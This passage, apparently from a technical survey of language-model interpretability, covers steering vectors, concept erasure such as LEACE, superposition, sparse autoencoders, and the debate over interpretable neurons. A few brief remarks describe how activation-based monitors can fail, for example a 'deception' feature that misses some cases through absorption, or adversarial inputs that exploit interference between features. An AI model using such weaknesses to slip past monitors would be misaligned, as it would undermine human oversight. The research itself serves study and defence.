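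Braun and colleagues built the vectors in seven ways, for instance by adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts, but none solved the problem and none was clearly best. The vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 with one another yet performed about equally well, so a vector that works is not necessarily the direction the model uses for the behaviour.

The agreement between the individual differences and their average did predict success. In the two-question example, the differences $(3,-1)$ and $(5,3)$ have an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the steering vector $(4,1)$. The differences $(1,6)$ and $(7,-4)$ have the same average but a similarity of only 0.56, so the two cases can't be told apart from the steering vector alone. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same 36 datasets, Braun (2025) measured how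 much cancels out in the averaging. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

The other predictor was how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering vector, compared with the spread within each group. The groups formed separate clusters for behaviours that steered well and overlapped for the others. A trained linear classifier could still separate the groups completely in the poorly steerable datasets, but this is weak evidence that the behaviour had a clean direction that the averaging had missed. Braun tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations that had trained it, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, however one labels them.

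One model is a narrow basis for a rule. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

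The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model, and controlling for the dataset or the layer barely weakened the correlation. Agreement in direction correlated with steerability nearly as strongly. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known concept direction. The ratio closely tracked how close the computed vector was to the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91), and had little to do with how many other features were active. This fits the idea that steering fails when the averaging finds the wrong direction. But the evidence from real models is only correlational, and both teams measured only preferences between fixed answers, so the same numbers may not hold for free-form writing.

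These measures predict how well a vector works across a dataset, but Gao and colleagues argue that its effect on a single prompt is much harder to predict. The ideal change for a prompt moves the current activation straight toward one that expresses the concept. A vector averaged over many prompts always deviates somewhat from that direction, and the deviation includes parts of other concepts, which may help or interfere. When Gao and colleagues reduced the deviation, outputs stayed coherent for longer, but the concept needed stronger steering to appear.

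They then compared pairs of prompts across 100 concepts. If the ideal push determined the outcome, prompts with similar ideal pushes should respond at similar strengths. In Gemma-2B-IT, the correlation was −0.034, essentially zero. They attribute this to there being more concepts than dimensions, so many different mixtures of concepts add up to the same push. Some other measurement might still predict the outcome for a single prompt. For now, a developer can estimate whether a steering vector will help on most requests, but not which requests it will make worse.

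### Steered activations and real prompts

When steering does succeed, it is tempting to conclude that the model "has it in it" to behave that way, and that the right prompt would bring the behaviour out. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that no prompt brings about the same internal state. Take a transformer with smooth activation functions and initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. Compute a difference-of-means vector from at least two examples on each side. Then for any two different prompts $s$ and $s'$,

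$$P\big(\text{steered activation on } s = \text{ordinary activation on } s'\big) = 0$$

The intuition is that prompts are made of discrete tokens, so one could list them all, and the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points will almost never give exactly another one.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, so a single setting of the weights with a nonzero distance is enough to show that the distance is nonzero for almost all settings. Mishra and colleagues construct such a setting. They rely on an earlier result to argue that the distance almost surely remains nonzero after a finite amount of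 training. Even if someone picks a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem rules out only exact equality, so it would also hold for a steering vector a billionth as long, which would have no noticeable effect. The experiments are more informative because they measure distances. Mishra and colleagues used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. On three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, it reconstructed the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. When they had it pick the nearest token at each position instead, it mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. The algorithm searches only prompts of the same length, and the theory does not yet cover near matches.

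So if researchers can steer a model into harmful behaviour, that alone is not evidence that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. The theorem doesn't rule it out either, because different activations can lead to the same words. The theorem also doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone can add the steering vector directly.

### Steering along a curve

How far an edit moves from ordinary activations depends partly on the path it takes. Engels and colleagues found that activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, so a straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes near the centre. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of that line is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are, and ordinary activations rarely fall there.

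In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested steering along a curve instead of a straight line. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve (a one-dimensional manifold) through the seven averages. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with successive points along this curve. They compared the results with steering along a straight line between the same two endpoints.

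Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's unsteered output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. The total deviation for weekdays was 0.34 with curved steering and 0.93 with straight steering. For people's ages, which lie along an open curve, the totals were 5.21 and 13.49. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, curved steering kept the model on average 2.8 times closer to its unsteered behaviour.

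They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a smooth sequence of outputs and searching for the activations that would produce it. The resulting path bent much like the fitted curve. The match was fairly good for weekdays (an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line) and weaker for ages (0.47 compared with 0.24).

This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Gupta and colleagues that the weekday circle consists of seven separate states with sudden jumps between them. They moved the day in the question at an early layer, while Wurgaft and colleagues edited the answer near the end of the network, where a point between Monday and Tuesday can simply mean that the model splits its probability between the two. Both routes also end at the same activation, so following the curve has no advantage for someone who only wants to turn Tuesday into Friday. The curve helps with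 the values in between, and using it requires a concept whose values someone can list and put in order. The calendar provides that order for weekdays, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for honesty.

### Hiding a concept from linear classifiers

Erasure has a more modest goal than steering, so it is easier to prove things about. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) starts from a condition called linear guardedness. Let $X$ be an activation and $Z$ the class it belongs to, such as male or female. A linear predictor computes scores $b + WX$ for the classes. The activations linearly guard $Z$ if, for every loss function that is convex in the scores, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. These loss functions include cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

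They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. To see why equal means are enough, take any linear predictor and any class $i$. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + WX,\, i) \mid Z = i\big] \;\ge\; L\big(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i],\, i\big) \;=\; L(b + W\mu,\, i)$$

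The last step uses the assumption that all class means equal the overall mean $\mu$. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs $b + W\mu$ for every activation. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor has equal or lower loss. Conversely, if the class means differ, a linear predictor trained with cross-entropy can achieve lower loss than every constant predictor.

The guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. Suppose class A sits at the corners $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ of a square and class B at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both means are $(0,0)$, so the condition holds. Yet a linear classifier that labels only $(1,1)$ as A gets three of the four corners right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns that AUROC can stay above chance when the means are equal.

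### The LEACE edit

Many edits make the class means equal. Setting every activation to zero would do it. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (allowing for a shift) that does so while moving the activations as little as possible on average. For a concept with two classes whose means differ by $\delta$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

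where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction measures how far $x$ leans towards one class, and the edit subtracts that much of $\delta$. In the general version, one first rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions ("whitening"), then projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, and finally undoes the rescaling.

The four words from the earlier example, whose mean is $(2,1)$, can serve as activations. Erasing gender uses $\delta = (2,0)$. The inverse covariance computed before gives $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = (2,-2)$ and $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta = 4$. King is at $(0,0)$, so $x - \mu = (-2,-1)$ and the fraction is $(-4+2)/4 = -0.5$. The edit therefore moves king to $(0,0) + 0.5\,(2,0) = (1,0)$. The table compares this edit with two others.

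| Word | Original | LEACE | Projecting out $\delta$ at right angles | One round of iterative projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) | (0,0) |
| queen | (2,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) | (1,1) |
| roi | (2,2) | (3,2) | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| reine | (4,2) | (3,2) | (2,2) | (3,3) |

LEACE erases gender by mapping king and queen to one point and roi and reine to another, and it leaves the difference between English and French unchanged at $(2,2)$. Orthogonal projection also erases gender, but it shrinks the language difference to $(0,2)$ and moves the words twice as far in mean squared distance.

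The last column shows an earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the classifier's direction, and repeats until no new classifier succeeds. In the example, the classifier with the widest margin uses the direction $(1,-1)$. After projecting it out, the male words average $(1,1)$ and the female words $(2,2)$, so gender is still partly visible. A second round removes that difference, but it also collapses all four words to a single point, which erases language too. The damage would be smaller in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions, but the cause is the same. The direction that best detects a concept is generally different from the one along which the means differ, so removing the first leaves part of the concept for another round to remove. LEACE never needs to remove more than one dimension for a two-class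 concept.

LEACE also doesn't require choosing a geometry for activation space, which matters because training does not single one out. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same edit is the smallest under every inner product. A later variant called SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines, makes a larger edit to preserve the relationship between the activations and a label needed for another task.

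### Hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers

In the square example, LEACE would change nothing because the class means are already equal. But the product of the two coordinates is always 1 for class A and −1 for class B. A small neural network can learn that rule, so the concept is still fully recoverable.

A linear classifier can also still recover the class if it is applied to one known group at a time. Suppose the second coordinate represents profession, with nurses at 1 and surgeons at −1. Among nurses, the first coordinate is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and among surgeons it is the reverse. The differences cancel only when the professions are pooled. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is about leaks of this kind, and contrasts the usual condition with a stricter one that has to hold separately within each group of the task.

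*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) proposes a method meant to prevent any classifier from recovering the concept. An encoder network turns the activation $x$ into a new vector $z$, and a decoder reconstructs $x$ from $z$ and the true class $c$. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for any statistical dependence between $z$ and $c$. Since the decoder receives the class separately, $z$ doesn't have to contain it, and the reconstruction term makes $z$ keep everything else.

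They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and $z$ is fully independent of the class, then no classifier of any kind can recover the class from $z$, and $z$ retains as much other information as possible. The proof assumes that the rest of the activation's content is independent of the concept. This assumption fails in their main test, on short biographies, because some professions have far more women than men, so a vector that preserves profession perfectly must reveal something about gender. Training is also not guaranteed to achieve perfect reconstruction or full independence.

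To measure the trade-off between erasing gender information and keeping profession information, Simai and colleagues trained new classifiers on the erased vectors, one to predict gender and one to predict which of 28 professions applied. They compared the results with Obliviator's, the strongest earlier nonlinear method, at similar levels of gender leakage.

| Source of the activations | Gender accuracy (lower is better) | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
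|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

For BERT, 56% is about as accurate as guessing. At 63%, the Llama vectors still reveal some information about gender. In each model, the new method keeps clearly more of the useful information than Obliviator does, even when Obliviator sees the profession labels during erasure. The gender percentages are for the classifiers that Simai and colleagues trained. A stronger classifier might predict gender more accurately, and the theorem rules that out only in the ideal case.

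The same network can also steer if the decoder is given a class other than the true one. Simai and colleagues edited the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B this way to make it less toxic. At a moderate strength, the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text looks to the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 3.81. An ordinary steering vector lowered toxicity about as much, to 0.076, but raised perplexity to 4.03. Stronger steering with the network cut toxicity to 0.018 but doubled the original perplexity, to 6.86, so strong steering still makes the text less natural even when the edit is curved.

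### What later layers can rebuild

Simai and colleagues tested erasure on vectors taken out of a model and passed to a separate classifier. Inside a running model, the next layer processes the erased activation, and layers can compute nonlinear functions. In the square example, an MLP needs two neurons to compute $|x_1 + x_2|$, which is 2 for class A and 0 for class B. Once the MLP adds this number to the residual stream, the class means differ again, and a linear probe at the next layer can detect the concept that LEACE had erased one layer earlier.

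Attention can also restore an erased concept. If someone erases gender at the position of the word "doctor", an earlier "she" may still carry it, and a later layer can copy it back to "doctor". Erasing gender at every position prevents this at that layer, but the model can still recover gender through nonlinear combinations.

Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at each layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that earlier edits have already changed. They used it to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech. If a layer rebuilds a linear difference, scrubbing removes it before the next layer can use it. But layers can still respond to traces of the concept that no linear classifier would detect. If a scrubbed model behaves as before, it may not need the concept, or it may be getting it in a form that the edit doesn't remove.

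## Recovering many features at once with sparse dictionaries

Probes, steering vectors and erasure all start from a concept that someone has named and collected examples of. They don't help with concepts that nobody thought to look for. To find those, researchers would have to break an activation down, without labels, into everything it represents.

Neurons, the hidden units of an MLP, are better candidates for meaningful units than single numbers in the residual stream, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

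### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", with a number for how strongly that property is present.

Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three features. The best it can do is to space their directions 120 degrees apart:

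$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The layer stores the sum of the active features' directions. The dot product of this sum with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −½, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by ½, an effect called interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes some of this interference.

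| Active features | Stored vector | Raw readings of 1, 2, 3 | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the probes recover it perfectly. When two are active, the readings identify the right pair but at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the layer looks the same as when none is. No other choice of linear probes would fix this. Perfect readings would require the table of each probe's response to each feature to be the 3 × 3 identity matrix, which has rank 3, but the layer has only two dimensions, so the table's rank is at most 2.

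Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard demonstration, in which a toy network is trained to compress a list of features into a smaller number of neurons and then reconstruct it. As the features become sparser, training packs more of them into shared dimensions, for instance five features into two neurons.

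Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove that a real model uses superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that these neurons also appear when a network stores a few features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons.

### Compressed sensing and the cost of linear readout

In the two-feature case, the layer has lost no information, and the readout causes the halved readings. The three directions add up to zero, so the combinations of strengths that fit the stored vector are exactly $(1+t,\, 1+t,\, t)$ for any number $t$. If strengths can't be negative, $t$ is at least zero, and the combination with the smallest total is $(1, 1, 0)$, which is correct.

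Compressed sensing is the theory of when this trick works. Put the feature directions in the columns of a matrix $A$ and let $x = Az$ be the activation. The decoder looks for the strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce $x$:

$$\min_{z'} \lVert z' \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az' = x$$

Results from 2006 show that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active, a suitable $A$ with $d = O(k \log(m/k))$ dimensions lets this decoder recover all of them exactly.

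A linear probe is a much simpler decoder, because it reads one feature without considering what else is active. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions a layer needs if linear probes are to read every feature to within an error $\epsilon$, whichever $k$ features are active. With constants that depend on $\epsilon$, they prove that

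$$d = O(k^2 \log m) \ \text{ is enough, and } \ d = \Omega\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right) \ \text{ is necessary.}$$

Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for joint recovery but roughly quadruples them for linear readout. To see where the square comes from, write $b_i$ for the probe for feature $i$. Its reading is

$$\hat z_i = z_i \langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle$$

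In the worst case, all the interference terms in the sum have the same sign, so each overlap $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ must be smaller than about $\epsilon/k$. The largest overlap among $m$ random directions is on the order of $\sqrt{\log m / d}$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon/k$ and solving for $d$ gives $d \approx k^2 \log m/\epsilon^2$.

Showing that no other arrangement does much better takes more work. The table of overlaps has rank at most $d$, and by a known theorem, a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this to every large subset of the features. They conclude that many pairs interfere, so there is some probe that $k$ different features all push in the same direction. That probe fails on an input containing those $k$ features. The joint decoder can handle such an input because it attributes each part of the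 activation to one feature and doesn't count it again for another.

If $k$ stays fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions under either kind of readout. So a layer a few thousand numbers wide could store millions of features, provided that few are active together.

The worst case may also be rare. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) assumes random directions and a set of active features chosen independently of them. Interference terms then have mixed signs and partly cancel, so $d = O(k \log m)$ is enough for linear readout to succeed with high probability. For a million features, 50 of them active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 7,600 dimensions if there is no other noise, which is in the range of real models. Guaranteeing the same error for every possible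 combination, with random directions, takes about 640,000, far more than real models have. But a monitor has to deal with people who choose their inputs on purpose, and they would look for the rare combinations that cause larger errors.

### The sparse autoencoder

Compressed sensing assumes that one knows the matrix $A$. Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained language model, so a sparse autoencoder learns them together with the strengths. Bereska and colleagues give its basic form. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $z$ of feature strengths, and the decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary directions $d_i$:

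$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad x' = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training on a large number of activations minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is high if the dictionary misses a large part of the activations. This term is not enough on its own, because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can reproduce any activation in infinitely many ways, most of which use many features at once. The second term penalizes the total strength of the features, as in the compressed sensing decoder, and favours explanations with few active features. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The dictionary directions need a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the strengths smaller and the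 directions longer.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate strengths. If a single feature is present at strength 1, the loss for an estimated strength $z$ is $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is minimized at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. A popular variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths.

The encoder is one linear map followed by a simple function, so it is fast enough to process billions of tokens. But Garg and colleagues show that adding such a function to a linear probe hardly increases the number of features the probe can read. Vompa concludes that standard sparse autoencoders have the same limits as linear readout, whereas a transformer has enough layers to decode in several steps. A model could therefore use features that the autoencoder misses, so failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks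 it. Vompa proposes an encoder that refines its estimate over several rounds.

### Is there one right dictionary?

Two teams who train autoencoders on the same model would like to get the same features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that an exact dictionary is unique under fairly strict conditions. Suppose that a dictionary of $M$ directions describes every activation exactly, with at most $K$ features active at a time. Suppose also that for some constant $\gamma > 0$,

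$$\lVert A v \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

The difference between two lists of $K$ active features has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, so this condition ensures that different lists never produce the same activation. The inputs must also include every combination of $K$ features in enough different proportions. If these conditions hold, no other dictionary of the same size can reproduce the activations with $K$ active features per input, and none can do so with fewer. Any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ active features for some inputs.

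Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks work better once the situations vary.

The last condition is hard for real text to meet, since even the whole internet contains only a minute fraction of all combinations of 50 features out of a million. The condition on $A$ can also fail. In the three-feature example, it holds for $K=1$ but fails for $K=2$. If strengths can be negative, features 1 and 2 together produce the same vector as feature 3 at strength −1, so no method could determine whether the layer had stored the pair or feature 3. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a more general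 version of the problem, showing that two encoders can share the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well, yet identify different features as active.

In practice, the features an autoencoder learns depend heavily on the random seed used to initialize training. Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only about 30% of their features. Nelson and colleagues show that the strengths are nearly unique even if the condition on the dictionary holds only for the combinations of features that actually occur, and this can be measured. Their modified autoencoder was more stable than the standard TopK design and reconstructed activations better, but this kind of stability doesn't show that the model uses those features.

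### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary, a broad feature such as "animal" often splits into narrower ones for cats, dogs and so on. This may be harmless, but the loss also causes a worse, related failure called absorption. Let $a$ be the direction for "animal" and $c$ a perpendicular direction for whatever distinguishes cats, both of length 1, so that a text about a cat produces $a + c$. Separate entries for $a$ and $c$ need a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2, while a single entry along $a + c$ needs only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The loss penalises total strength, so it favours the combined entry, and the "animal" feature stops activating on cats but still activates on other animals. Someone who checks only the texts that activate it will find animals every time. If the feature were "deception" instead, a monitor built on it could miss some kinds of deception,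 and checking the texts it correctly flagged would not reveal the problem.

Peng and colleagues think both failures may be partly due to dictionary size. They prove that, under their assumptions, dictionaries that are too small still recover the most common true features, and that dictionaries with suitable sparsity recover more of them as they grow. Broad features that split at a medium size should then return alongside the narrow ones at a larger size. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors for search, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, while principal component analysis, an older method, mostly shared none and never more than 15%. For word prefixes, places and species, recovery at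 every level of the hierarchy was best at one of the two largest sizes. These results are encouraging, but about 30% of the features in the size-4,096 dictionaries lacked a match in at least one larger size, which is a problem for anyone who needs one particular feature. The tests also didn't include chatbots.

### Separating real features from lucky ones

With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost anything by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) adapted a statistical method called knockoffs to limit false discoveries. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews using the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of the small model Pythia-70M.

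For each feature, the method makes an artificial twin that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the reviews. Enkhbayar then fitted one classifier to originals and twins together and gave each feature a score $W$, the size of the original's coefficient minus the size of its twin's. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of scores below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless features score above $t$, and the method raises $t$ until

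$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -t\}}{\#\{W \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

This left 129 features at a threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 others can have scored below −0.158. On average over repetitions, no more than a tenth of the selected features should be false.

The guarantee holds only if the twins are drawn from the correct joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, which is a doubtful fit for feature values that are often exactly zero and never negative. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, but a good feature for place names would also fail this test, because it is irrelevant to whether someone liked a film.

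Such controls are needed even when an autoencoder has a high interpretability score. Shi and colleagues describe experiments from 2026 in which some autoencoders' directions barely moved from their random starting points, yet these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Are the features useful?

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would work better on new kinds of prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up on accidental patterns in the training set. But the ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A detector with a single dictionary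 feature couldn't fit the training data, and one with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap with the ordinary probe.

The team moved most of its effort to other work, though it still found dictionaries useful for spotting spurious patterns in datasets. Supervised probes should do best on concepts that people can name and label, such as harmful intent, so the result is weaker evidence about using dictionaries to search for unknown concepts.

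Dictionary features also performed poorly at steering at first. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, scored methods from 0 to 2 on how well they brought a named concept into a model's answers without making the answers worse. Averaged over two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, dictionary features scored 0.17, difference-of-means vectors 0.24, and asking for the concept in the prompt 0.89. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* is a 2026 reply to AxBench.

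A method that "can outperform" others may still do poorly on average if the choice of feature matters, and there is good reason to think it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed that the features that respond to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that produce it in the output. Excluding features with little effect on the output from the candidates improved steering scores two- to threefold, enough to compete with supervised methods. So the negative results seem to be partly due to how people picked features from the dictionary. Developers do use such edits. For example, Anthropic suppressed dictionary features during an audit of a Claude model. However, steering with these features can have side effects on other behaviour.

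### The dispute over legible neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that work on sparse dictionaries was wrong to assume that individual neurons can't be interpreted. Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition, in which a car feature in InceptionV1 appeared to spread over unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out, so the car feature was never stored there. He attributes the network's messy last layer to its architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret.

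In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. By his account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one idea and expanded from it. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He cautions that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

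*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tested a newer Qwen model more systematically. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers, chosen afresh for each input, raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a stricter test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

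Research outside Goodfire gives some support to the narrower claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features for tracing a model's computations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it contributes "John" in both cases. In their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

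The critics mostly object to the larger conclusion. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because someone can understand a model's individual parts without understanding how they work together.

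An explanation of any one prediction has more parts in a larger model, even though the model needs a smaller share of its neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

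The dispute also does not affect most of the case for dictionaries in the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the stream, where the need for space is greater, but not in the neurons, because interference everywhere would make the computation too noisy. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but probes and steering vectors would still have to deal with overlapping features because they usually work on the stream.

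Neurons have a clear advantage over the features in a learned dictionary because they are part of the model and don't change with an autoencoder's random seed. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Answering it requires testing claims about how neurons or dictionary features work together.

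## Testing whether a network carries out a hypothesised algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a network computes. The two must give the same answers, and changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The second condition is needed because many algorithms can give the same answers. Lindsey and colleagues followed this logic when they replaced the network's representation of Texas with that of California in the Dallas sentence.

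### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes the intermediate sum $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. The researcher also has to guess where the network stores $S$, for example in a certain group of neurons $L$. The test has four steps:

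1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at $L$.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the activations at $L$ with the recorded ones and let the later layers compute as usual.
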